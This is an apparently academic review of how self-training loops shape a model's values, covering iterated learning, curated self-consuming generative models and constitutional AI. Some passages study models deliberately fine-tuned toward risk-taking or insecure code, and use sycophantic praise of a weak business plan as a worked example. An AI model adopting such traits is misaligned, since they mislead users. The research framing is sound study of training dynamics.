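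### Keeping the original labels in every round

Collapse to zero is avoidable. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, train each new model on a weighted average of the original labels, with weight α, and the previous model's predictions, with weight 1 − α. They write λ for the penalty strength and hold it constant. If m is the share of a component that remains after one round, the share after the next is

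m′ = d/(d + λ) · [(1 − α) · m + α]

Setting m′ equal to m and solving gives the fixed point

m = d/(d + λ/α)

A single ridge regression on the original labels with penalty λ/α leaves exactly this share. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, components with d of 10, 1 and 0.1 keep about 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01 of their original size. The two weaker components permanently keep more than they would after five rounds without the original labels.

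The slope of this map is (1 − α)·d/(d + λ), which is always below 1, so the initial predictions don't affect the endpoint. As in the mixed loop, changing the retained labels shifts the endpoint in direct proportion. The labels anchor the endpoint, much as the faithfulness term in formal models of reflection penalizes departures from a person's initial commitments.

The result also shows that repetition adds little, since running the loop forever with α = 0.1 gives the same model as fitting the seed labels once with a penalty ten times as strong. Lowering α removes fine distinctions in the seed labels faster than broad ones, so the model doesn't keep a uniformly weakened copy of the labels.

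Borup and Andersen derive the best α for each round, but their formula needs a validation set with true labels. When people disagree about the right verdicts, the choice of that set determines whose verdicts the model should approach.

*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning personal preferences, also keeps the original labels. It trains a reward model on a few labeled comparisons, uses it to label more, and then trains on both sets with weights α and 1 − α. It resets the reward model to random parameters before each round, so the first reward model affects later rounds only through its pseudo-labels, while the labeled comparisons affect every round directly. Borup and Andersen's theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so its exact formula for the endpoint doesn't apply here.

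### What carries over to value judgments

These theorems show where the loop ends up and that this endpoint is correct. The first result doesn't require any moral truth. In Frei and colleagues' algorithm, each update uses only the unlabeled points and the current classifier, so the arrangement of the points determines the two endpoints. True labels are used only to measure accuracy, so the classifier would move in exactly the same way if the "true" labeling of the two clusters were a matter of opinion.

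The second kind of claim needs a true labeling that follows the structure of the data. Wei and colleagues assume that every example has exactly one correct class. They tested expansion on artificially generated images, where an altered picture of a dog usually remains a picture of a dog. In moral cases, one detail can change the verdict. Descriptions of borrowing someone's car with and without permission may differ by a single word. If the model treats such cases as neighbors, training for consistency pushes it to give both the same verdict, even if the seed labels distinguish them correctly.

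Designers can influence this through the alterations they choose. If they require the same verdict when the people in a story change names, they assume that names are morally irrelevant. They make a more controversial assumption if they require the same verdict when the victim changes from a stranger to a relative. The choice of alterations can therefore affect the final values as much as the seed labels do. The choice of unlabeled cases also matters, because adding many cases of one kind can change which direction varies most.

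The initial classifier still matters if it relies on the wrong feature. Takahashi and Frei et al. both describe an earlier analysis of data with a spurious feature, which has no bearing on the true label. With self-training, the classifier learned to ignore that feature, provided it depended on the feature only slightly at the start. If the approved examples in a small seed set are all politely worded, the initial classifier may depend heavily on politeness, and then the result doesn't apply.

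Uneven class sizes create a further difficulty for a value learner, since most of the everyday conduct it judges may be acceptable. Takahashi found that with very unequal classes, self-training still improved on the initial classifier but did much worse than training on true labels. This happens because, over many rounds, the weights can grow out of proportion to the bias term, a constant added to every score that makes a yes more or less likely overall. Holding the bias term at its initial value and gradually changing the labels from soft to yes-or-no brought performance close to that of training on true labels. With this correction, the seed labels permanently set the model's overall tendency to approve, while the unlabeled data refine the distinctions it draws.

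## Repeated imitation: random drift and convergence to the prior

Some self-labeling loops have no reward, and each model learns to imitate a sample of the previous model's answers to a batch of prompts. An imitator without bias drifts at random until it gives only one answer, and the seed labels affect only how likely each answer is to be the one that remains. If the learner has a bias, the seed labels can lose all influence, because the bias acts in every round and the labels act only once.

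### Drift in a learner without bias

Suppose a model recommends honesty over tact in 70% of its answers. In the copying loop with a finite sample, the next model is trained on a random sample of N of those answers and reproduces the share in that sample exactly. If the current share is p, the next share has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N, and the deviations accumulate from round to round.

Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, or neutral evolution. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral evolution*, proposes it as a baseline model of language change, in which speakers copy the forms they hear without preferring any. Every form but one eventually dies out, unless speakers sometimes produce a form they didn't copy.

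One measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen answers disagree, 2p(1 − p). If p′ is the next share, then

average of 2p′(1 − p′) = (1 − 1/N) · 2p(1 − p)

With 50 samples per round, average diversity falls by 2% each round, from 0.42 at the start to 0.15 after 50 rounds and 0.06 after 100. On average, a run takes about 60 rounds to reach a single answer.

The average share of honest answers across many runs stays at 0.7, and each run ends at either 0 or 1, so honesty must take over in 70% of runs. The seed labels set only the odds of each result. If one run starts at 70% honest answers and another at 30%, they end with the same answer 42% of the time. In another 9%, each ends with the answer that was in the minority at its start. A larger sample slows the drift without changing the odds. With 5,000 samples per round, a run takes about 6,000 rounds on average to reach 0 or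 1.

Drift is one cause of model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear first. A view that the model expresses 1% of the time has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, and if it is absent, a model that only copies what it sees can't recover it. Drift has no preferred direction, so losing views in the same direction in run after run suggests a bias. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) reports that GPT-2 became progressively more right-leaning as it trained on its own text, even when countermeasures reduced model collapse. A bias explains such a steady shift more easily than drift does.

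### Why Bayesian learners return to their prior

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it on the data to get a posterior probability. Even a flat prior, which treats every share of honest answers as equally likely, pulls the average share away from its seed value. If the learner adopts the mean of its posterior after seeing k honest answers out of N, its new share is (k + 1)/(N + 2), as if it had seen one extra answer of each kind. With 50 samples per round, the average share moves from 0.7 toward 0.5 and covers half the distance in about 18 rounds. The two extra answers act like the fixed outside labels in the mixed loop.

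*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves a general result of this kind. In iterated learning, each learner learns from data the previous learner produced. All learners share a prior P(h). Each sees data d, samples one hypothesis from its posterior P(h | d), and uses it to generate data for the next learner.

Suppose that in some round the learner's hypothesis follows the prior. The data it generates then have overall probability P(d), and by Bayes' rule P(h | d) · P(d) equals P(d | h) · P(h). The next learner therefore adopts h with probability

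Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. The prior is therefore a fixed point. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it is the only one, and the chain approaches it from every start.

For example, suppose a base model has a prior of 0.8 for "honesty comes first" and 0.2 for "kindness comes first". Each round passes on a single verdict, which points to the wrong principle 10% of the time. The posterior for honesty is 0.973 after a verdict for honesty and 0.308 after a verdict for kindness. If the previous model put honesty first, the next does so with probability 0.9 · 0.973 + 0.1 · 0.308, or about 0.91. If the previous model put kindness first, the probability is 0.1 · 0.973 + 0.9 · 0.308, or about 0.37. The table gives the probability that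 the model puts honesty first.

| Rounds | Started with honesty | Started with kindness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both columns approach the prior of 0.8, but a single run keeps switching between the two principles indefinitely. The prior determines only how much time the run spends on each, so if the designers stop after many rounds, the final model's principle is a matter of chance.

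Griffiths and Kalish point out that the prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, including what the learner has learned from other data. For a language model that restarts from the base model in every round, this includes the effects of pretraining. They also describe an exception in which verdicts never point to the wrong principle, so the principle never changes between rounds and the seed determines the outcome.

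People show the same pull toward a prior. Kalish (2007) confirmed the prediction in chains of people who learned relationships between two quantities from one another. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment in which the first person saw points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine steps, the points lay along a rising line.

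### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could instead adopt whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior probability. In the example, a kind verdict lowers the probability of honesty to 0.308, so this learner always follows the latest verdict. It switches principles 10% of the time, whichever one it holds, so the long-run share of honesty is 0.5 rather than the prior of 0.8. If the prior for honesty is 0.95, a kind verdict lowers it only to 0.68, so the learner always picks honesty and the long-run share is 1. The long-run share is 0.5 for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9, and 1 for any prior above 0.9.

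The prior matters more when some verdicts are uninformative. Suppose half of them concern cases where the same act is both honest and kind. After such a verdict, the maximizing learner picks the hypothesis with the higher prior. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the long-run share of honesty is then 92%, whether its prior is 0.51 or 0.89. For learners who sample, the long-run share would still equal the prior.

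Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths show how strong this amplification can be in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. Their artificial languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, and a language is fully regular if all its meanings share a class. The learners' prior gives the four fully regular languages a combined probability of only 2.3%. When maximizing learners pass on ten examples per generation, with 5% noise, these languages end up with 58% of the probability, and with three examples they end up with 84%. The ranking of the languages in the prior often affects the outcome more than the size of the differences between their prior probabilities.

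A value learner may be in a similar position, because most everyday cases don't distinguish one moral principle from another. If it always picks the most probable principle, a slight preference in the base model could grow into a near-universal rule, especially when each round passes on few informative cases.

### How more data slows forgetting

In the honesty example, each round passes on only one verdict. With more verdicts per round, a sampling learner is less likely to mistake one principle for the other, so the influence of the starting point lasts longer. The table shows how many rounds pass before half of that influence disappears.

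| Verdicts per round | Rounds to lose half the starting influence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 290 |

The prior remains the only fixed point in all three cases, but a loop with ten verdicts per round could run for a long time without getting near it. Chazelle and Wang prove that the chance of switching hypotheses falls exponentially with the amount of data.

They also show that a slowly growing sample can preserve the seed forever. If the seed is "kindness comes first", their formula requires 34 verdicts in the first round and 77 in the thousandth to keep the chance that the seed has been lost below 5% at every round. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the round number. Convergence to the prior therefore depends on a bounded sample size as well as a Bayesian learner.

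### Iterated prompting of language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the theory to GPT-4 without changing its weights. In one task, the model read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each kind of question and interpreted the final answers as samples from the model's prior.

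In a coin-flipping task, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. That prediction determined the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Most chains of repeated predictions ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if the model's prior favored completely biased coins.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, give a different explanation. A model that predicts the proportion of heads it has just seen would produce neutral drift, which also ends at the extremes. To distinguish the two explanations, they varied the starting number of heads. For GPT-4o mini, the chance of ending at all heads matched the starting share of heads, as expected under drift. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models, the final distribution was the same from every start and was not concentrated at both extremes.

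GPT-4o ended near 100% heads from every start. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only state where a chain could get stuck. This small bias against one answer determined the endpoint, even though the model otherwise seemed to copy proportions. On the life-expectancy task, all six models ended with similar distributions from different starts. Whether a model's endpoint depends on its start can therefore vary with the kind of question.

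### Retraining on self-generated text

Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), extend the theory to self-training. They assume that learners pick the most probable hypothesis and conclude that belief eventually concentrates on a peak of the prior. If a filter excludes some hypotheses, the peak is among those that remain. This result is too strong as stated, because in the honesty example with a prior of 0.8, maximizing learners keep switching and favor neither principle in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish's analysis of maximizing learners predicts a spread of hypotheses around the peak, whose width depends on how often learners switch. Ren and colleagues tested their account on several language models, but in the main test the models learned only from examples in their prompts.

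Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained the weights of two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, they had the latest model produce 50,000 continuations of short prompts, then trained the original base model on them. Restarting from the base model each time kept the prior the same. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

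Guo and colleagues' most relevant comparison for seed data used two starting collections of text, one natural and one generated from an artificial grammar with no irregular forms. They scored how closely similarity in meaning between sentences matched similarity in grammatical form.

| Generation | Natural text | Regular text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

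The gap between the two shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, which is within the range across random seeds. This supports convergence to a shared endpoint, but the evidence comes from only two starting collections and one grammatical feature. Guo and colleagues also cite the agreement among their five random seeds as evidence against "seed-specific endpoints". Those runs all started from the same text, so their agreement shows that chance had little effect but doesn't test whether different starting text would lead to a different endpoint.

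Other results point to a bias rather than neutral drift. The share of regular forms among English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and by the third generation the model was writing "wringed". The share of regular forms also rose in German and Turkish. Rare grammatical constructions kept only 32% of their diversity, while the most common kept 88%. Smaller training sets sped up the process, as the theory predicts. The loop settled by generation 15 with 5,000 passages per generation, compared with an estimated 25 to 30 generations with 50,000.

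Part of the bias came from how the models generated text. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even likelier, so each generation included some sharpening. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of regular verb forms reached 0.92. It still reached 0.81 at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the relative probabilities of words unchanged, so sharpening doesn't account for the whole increase.

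Selection also changed the endpoint. When a larger model rated the passages on how well they conveyed their content, and training used only the top 70%, the score for matching meaning and form stayed at 0.48. With a random 70%, the score was 0.33, about the same as with no selection.

### Where neural networks depart from the theory

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established when fine-tuning approximates sampling from a posterior. Fine-tuning may be closer to picking the most probable hypothesis, in which case the endpoint can differ greatly from the prior. But repeated learning can move toward the learner's bias even without exact Bayesian updating. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes chains of small neural networks that started with random meanings for quantity words. After 300 generations, the chains had produced meanings of a kind that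 the networks learn easily.

A network may also lack a single coherent prior. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT's predictions for different gaps in a sentence need not fit any one probability distribution over sentences. If a chain replaces the words in a fixed order, its endpoint can depend on that order. Models that generate text from left to right define one distribution over texts, but this doesn't guarantee that they update on examples as Bayes' rule requires.

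The theorem also requires every learner to have the same prior. When learners with different biases share a chain, the stronger biases tend to dominate, according to work summarized in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*. This could matter when a company trains its model on another company's output.

A loop that continues from the previous model, instead of restarting from the base model, breaks the assumption in a different way, because each posterior becomes the next prior. In the honesty example, a seed of one honest verdict raises the model's belief in honesty from 0.8 to 0.973. The model then generates verdicts from its current beliefs and updates on them as if they were new evidence. Its belief stays the same on average, but each run moves toward certainty one way or the other, so the model ends up certain of honesty in 97.3% of runs. If the seed is a kind verdict instead,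 it ends up certain of honesty in 30.8% of runs. The seed labels again set the odds, as in neutral drift, whereas restarting from the base model would erase their influence.

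## Selection by a fixed judge and the effect of outside data

In a loop of pure imitation, an answer spreads only by chance or because the learner's bias favors it. Many training loops add a judge that chooses which answers the next model learns from. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers users four pictures per request, and the public training set JourneyDB collects the ones they choose to enlarge. If the judge's standards never change, the answers it scores highest come to dominate, even if they were rare at the start. The seed labels then matter mainly because they affect which answers the model produces at all, and steadily adding outside data can remove even that influence.

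### How a judge's choices change the model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what such a loop does to a model that learns perfectly from unlimited data. For a given question, let p_t(y) be the probability of answer y at round t, and let r(y) be its reward, the judge's fixed score. The model produces K candidates, and the judge picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The next model reproduces the distribution of the picked answers exactly.

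With two candidates, the judge picks y over z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)) = 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

Since y can be either of the two candidates, its next share is

p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · 2 · Σ_z p_t(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The sum is the probability that y beats a random answer from the same model. An answer's share grows if this probability is above one half, and can at most double in one round.

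In a very large pool, the candidates' values of exp(r) average out to their mean under the model, and the update becomes

p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · exp(r(y)) / (average of exp(r) under p_t)

After T rounds, the share of y is proportional to p_0(y) · exp(T · r(y)). Ferbach and colleagues note that preference training gives the same policy if its reference is the initial model and β = 1/T. Running more rounds is therefore equivalent to lowering β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the initial model.

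Suppose a friend asks the model for feedback on a weak business plan. The initial model praises the plan with probability 0.80, names its flaws with probability 0.15, and asks questions that expose the flaws with probability 0.05. The judge gives praise a reward of 0 and each of the other two answers a reward of 1. The table lists the probabilities in that order.

| Rounds | Two candidates | Very large pool |
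|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 / 0.21 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.63 / 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.35 / 0.49 / 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.30 / 0.53 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.73 / 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.02 / 0.73 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.75 / 0.25 |

### Which answers survive

Both columns approach 0 / 0.75 / 0.25. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the limit always contains only the answers with the highest reward, in their initial proportions. The factor that multiplies an answer's share depends only on its reward. Naming flaws and asking questions have the same reward, so they grow by the same factor and their ratio stays at 3 to 1.

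The fixed points are the distributions in which all the answers have the same reward. A model that always praises is therefore at a fixed point, but an unstable one. If one answer in a thousand named the flaws instead, the share of such answers would at first grow about 2.7-fold per round with large pools and 1.5-fold with pairs. With a fixed judge, praise loses from any start that includes a better-scoring answer, whereas in the loop that rewards the model's own confidence, it would have won because it started with an 80% share.

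An answer with an initial probability of zero never appears, because the update only multiplies existing probabilities. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of zero, but a rare answer can be missing from a finite sample, and the judge can't pick an answer that the model didn't produce. Seed data can therefore change the outcome by making a rare kind of answer common enough to appear in the sample.

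When the judge scores two answers equally, selection doesn't hold their 3 to 1 ratio in place. With finite samples, neutral drift eventually leaves only one of them, and in 75% of runs the one left is the answer that names the flaws.

Exact ties are probably uncommon, and the limit is very sensitive to small differences in reward. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that when some answers score almost as high as the best, a slight change in the rewards can produce a limit that shares no answers with the old one. For example, if asking questions had a reward of 1.01, its share would end at 100% instead of 25%. But with large pools it would take about 110 rounds to reach the same share as naming the flaws, so in a loop of ten rounds the initial proportions would matter far more than the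 extra 0.01.

The judge can also change a trait that it doesn't score directly. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on ten kinds of object, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This reward didn't explicitly favor any class, but the class proportions became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge that rewards confident moral verdicts could likewise spread whichever moral view the model states most confidently.

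### Adding outside data to every round

Now suppose that a fraction α of every training set comes from a fixed outside source, in which answer y has share p_ref(y). The judge's picks make up the rest:

p_{t+1}(y) = α · p_ref(y) + (1 − α) · (share of y among the judge's picks)

For large pools, setting p_{t+1} equal to p_t and solving gives the fixed point that Zhao and colleagues derive:

p*(y) = α · p_ref(y) / (1 − (1 − α) · exp(r(y))/c)

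Here c is the average of exp(r) under p* itself. The initial model doesn't appear in the formula.

In the business-plan example, suppose the outside data are human answers, of which 50% praise the plan, 10% name its flaws and 40% ask questions. The model still starts at 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05.

| Outside share of training data | Praise | Name flaws | Ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
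| 10% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

With 10% outside data, the judge still keeps praise down to 8%, although half of the outside answers are praise. But the ratio of naming flaws to asking questions changes from the initial model's 3:1 to the outside data's 1:4. Near the endpoint, the influence of the initial ratio halves about every 12 rounds. A small amount of outside data therefore has little effect where the judge has a clear preference, but it eventually determines the outcome where the judge has none. Retained labels in regression also remove the influence of the initial predictions, but here the judge's preference compounds over the rounds until the outside data balance it.

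Even with outside data, the initial model can affect where training ends up if those data lack an answer that the judge rewards very highly. Suppose the initial model sometimes offers to rewrite the plan, the judge gives this offer a reward of 2, and the outside data contain no such offer. With large pools and 10% outside data, the share of answers making this offer would grow about 2.6-fold per round near the endpoint in the table. A model that rarely makes the offer at first ends up making it often, but one that never makes it at first never will. For large pools, Zhao and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the outside data cover everything the initial model can produce.

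A simpler safeguard when the judge picks from K candidates is to keep K(1 − α) below 1, where 1 − α is the fraction of the training data that comes from selection. Selection can multiply an answer's share by at most K, so under this condition the share of any answer missing from the outside data must shrink to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop is then a contraction, so every initial model leads to the same endpoint, and small changes in the rewards move that endpoint only slightly. The condition requires more than half the data to come from outside when the judge compares pairs, and more than five-sixths when it picks from six candidates. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop always converges with less outside data. In the business-plan example, any positive share of outside data is enough, because the outside data contain all three answers.

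Above the same threshold, Ferbach and colleagues bound how far the model can move from the outside data if it starts there. With pairs and 75% outside data, no answer's share ever exceeds 1.5 times its share in the outside data. For loops without a judge, they extend Bertrand and colleagues' stability result to any proportion of synthetic data, provided the model class can match the real data closely enough. With a judge, the real data are a fixed point only if all of their answers have the same reward.

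Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, tested outside data on an image generator. The judge initially preferred either airplanes or cats, and its preference then shifted slowly toward the model's output. Without outside data, the airplane judge raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and the cat judge moved the model toward cats. With 90% outside data, spread evenly over ten classes, the proportions stayed close to even under both judges. Wei and colleagues call these "different initializations", but both runs started from the same pretrained generator and differed in the judge's preference. The experiment therefore shows that a large share of outside data can counteract a judge's preference, but it doesn't test whether such data erases differences between initial models. The paper's convergence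 theorem doesn't cover the experiment either, because with a judge this decisive it would apply only if fewer than one image in ten billion were synthetic.

The composition of the outside data can matter as much as the amount. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output under a judge that preferred airplanes. All four fell below 8% when half of each training set was evenly distributed outside data. They all stayed above 8% at round 20 when a third was outside data with proportions designed to protect those classes.

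### When judges disagree

Zhao and colleagues model disagreement by adding random noise to a shared reward, with a separate draw for each candidate, as if a different rater scored each one. In a large pool, an answer's share then grows in proportion to the average of exp(score) over the raters. The loop therefore behaves as if it had a single judge, and the answers with the highest average come to dominate the pool.

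This average can favor divisive answers. If every rater gives one answer a score of 1, while half give another answer a 2 and the rest give it a 0, both answers have a mean score of 1. But the average of exp(score) is 2.72 for the first and 4.19 for the second, so the second wins even though half the raters prefer the first.

The outcome changes if one rater compares all the candidates in a pool. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop that draws one of two judges at random for each choice, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. For large pools, the update is

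p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · [q · exp(r₁(y))/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(y))/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) under the current model. Dividing by a separate average for each judge guarantees each one a fixed share of the picks. As the second judge's favorite becomes rare, that judge still makes a fraction 1 − q of the choices and picks the rare answer whenever it has a strong enough preference.

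With only two answers, we can solve for the endpoint. Let each judge score its own favorite D above the other answer, and let q be at least one half. The first judge's favorite settles at a share of

q + (2q − 1)/(exp(D) − 1)

as long as D is greater than log(q/(1 − q)). With q = 0.7 and D = 2, this is 0.76, whatever the initial shares, provided both answers are present. If D is too small, the first judge's favorite takes over completely. A judge that makes 10% of the choices can preserve its favorite only if D is above 2.2.

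Falahati and colleagues prove a more general result for two groups of favored answers, whose shares approach q and 1 − q as the judges' preferences become stronger. In an idealized case where each judge is indifferent among the answers within a group, the initial proportions inside each group stay the same. They also show that the q to 1 − q split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, meaning that it maximizes the product of the two judges' gains after they are raised to the powers q and 1 − q. Each judge's gain is its improvement over the outcome in which the other judge's favorites make up all the answers.

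The bargaining result compares only mixtures of the two sets of favorites, and the convergence proof assumes that all other answers become less common. A good compromise can violate this assumption. If q is one half and both judges have strong preferences, an answer that each judge scores within about 0.7 of its own favorite will become more common. In a simulation with points on a plane, the model kept both groups when the judges' favorite points were far apart, but moved to the region between them when the distance fell below about 2.

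Experiments with images fit the theory less well. When two judges with different favorite classes each made half the choices, the model kept a variety of classes. When one judge made 30% of the choices and the other made 70%, the entropy of the classes was 0.04, where zero means that only one class remains. A stable 30 to 70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the less frequent judge had almost no lasting effect.

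### Two judges in sequence: the Alignment Game

In *The Alignment Game* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues also study two judges who act in turn, the Owner and the Public. The Owner develops the model and picks the outputs it trains on. After release, the Public uses the new model and picks among its outputs by sharing or upvoting them. The picked outputs join the dataset from which the Owner picks next. Both judges follow the same choice rule as in Ferbach and colleagues' loop, and their rewards never change. The original human data shrink to a negligible share of the dataset.

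The paper describes three cases. If the Owner and the Public have the same favorite answers, only those answers survive, in their initial proportions. If their favorites partly overlap, only the shared favorites survive. If they have no favorite in common, the only answers that survive are the ones the Public likes best among the Owner's favorites.

The third result doesn't hold for every loop of this kind. Suppose both filters act on the model's answers in every round, with large pools. One round multiplies each answer's share by exp(r_O) · exp(r_P), up to a constant, where r_O and r_P are the two rewards, so the order of the filters doesn't matter. The answer with the highest total reward wins. If the Owner scores three answers 1, 0.9 and 0 and the Public scores them 0, 0.9 and 1, the second answer wins, although neither scores it highest.

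The Owner has an advantage only if its filter has more effect than the Public's. In the paper's simulation with points on a plane, the Owner picks from the whole accumulated dataset in every round, while the Public picks only among new points. The points ended up in the Owner's preferred region. A test with the language model GPT-2 is harder to interpret. The two sides preferred different lengths, and the responses settled at about four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so this could be a compromise or a win for the Owner.

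The paper's impossibility theorem states that if the two sides' favorites differ, the loop can't have all three of these properties:

- Full coverage: answers that only the Owner favors and answers that only the Public favors both keep a positive share forever.
- Symmetric influence: exchanging the two sides' rewards leaves the final distribution unchanged.
- Independence from initialization: all initial models that give every answer some probability lead to the same final distribution.

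In the large-pool version, an Owner-only favorite and a Public-only favorite can both survive only if they have exactly the same total reward. The loop never changes the ratio between answers with equal totals, so their final shares depend on their initial shares. Full coverage therefore rules out independence from initialization. According to the paper's account of the three regimes, full coverage is impossible even without the other two conditions.

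The argument assumes that every answer must pass both filters. Falahati and colleagues state the theorem for every recursive mechanism built on this choice rule. That is too broad, because a mechanism that draws one judge at random for each choice can satisfy all three conditions. For example, with q = 1/2 and two answers, one favored by each side, each answer ends with a share of one half whenever both are present at the start. Swapping the two sides does not change this result.

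### Forecasting the direction of a language model's values

The theory predicts the endpoint when the reward of every answer is known. In practice, designers may only be able to measure some trait, such as a taste for risk, and observe which answers the judge prefers. Biologists face a similar problem when they predict how selective breeding will change a trait, and their equations carry over. With large pools, the average of a trait v changes in one round by

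covariance of v and exp(r) / average of exp(r)

The covariance is zero if the answers don't vary in the trait or if the judge's scores are unrelated to it.

In July 2026, one researcher tested this approach on two language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned the models to tend either to take risks or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. The judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the trait again on separate prompts. The measure of risk-taking was the share of answers that chose the risky gamble. For insecure code, the original base model rated the trained model's descriptions of its own coding habits from 0 to 1.

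The forecast multiplied the spread of the trait (its standard deviation among the six candidates) by agreement (the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences). This product estimates how far the trait's average among the kept answers will differ from its average among all six. It needs no extra constant because keeping the best two of six raises the average of a bell-shaped score by about 0.95 standard deviations, which is close to 1.

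Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variance in this difference. This is partly arithmetic, since the judge's preferences determine which answers it keeps. Training also moved the model close to the average of the kept answers, which is more informative. Using that average to predict the next measurement gave a mean error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

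Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with a mean error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.431, but that baseline is easy to beat when values move a lot. The forecast error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the change in values came in the early rounds, before they leveled off. When the researcher added realistic noise to the forecast, 89% of observed final values fell inside bands meant to contain 80%.

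Two interventions, each tried in a single run, worked as the equations predict. In one run, the value was stuck because the candidates had become too similar for the judge's choices to have much effect. Adding answers from the base model to the pool restored the spread, and the value began to move in the direction the judge favored. The judge can still reject outside answers in the pool, unlike those added to the training set. In the other run, a model had become almost always risk-seeking. Replacing its judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer reversed the trend.

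Agreement often changed during a run, and this caused most of the remaining error. Even a judge with fixed standards can favor risky answers in one pool and cautious answers in another. If it rewards detail, for example, risky answers gain only while they are more detailed. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, such changes raised some values and lowered others. These changes can't be forecast from the first round. The experiment was also small, with two traits, two model families and short loops that trained on only a few selected answers per round.

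## When the model judges itself by written principles

When a model scores its own answers against written principles, the principles stay the same, but the model interpreting them changes with every round of training. If it continues to score each answer the same way, the starting model's habits fade. If it favors answers it already tends to give, those habits have a permanent influence, and so do any seed labels that shaped them.

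### Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models

Developers call such a list of principles a constitution. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022, and TDWI (2026) describes its two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against the principles and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training data. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and a separate model picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better. These picks replace human preference labels, so the phase is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

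Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, merge the two roles. As Fu and colleagues describe the method, one model writes candidate answers to unlabeled prompts and scores them, and the model trained on those scores becomes the next round's judge. (Their own theorem replaces the scoring with raw log-probability.)

In both methods, the text of the principles can be the only human input. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines whose judgment the AI then extends to new cases. In ordinary constitutional AI it is the designers' judgment, while in "collective" constitutional AI it is that of a representative group. In "inverse" constitutional AI, a language model extracts the principles from human annotations. This would make the influence of seed labels unusually lasting, because the extracted principles are used in every later round, whereas the influence of labels that only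 train the first model can fade.

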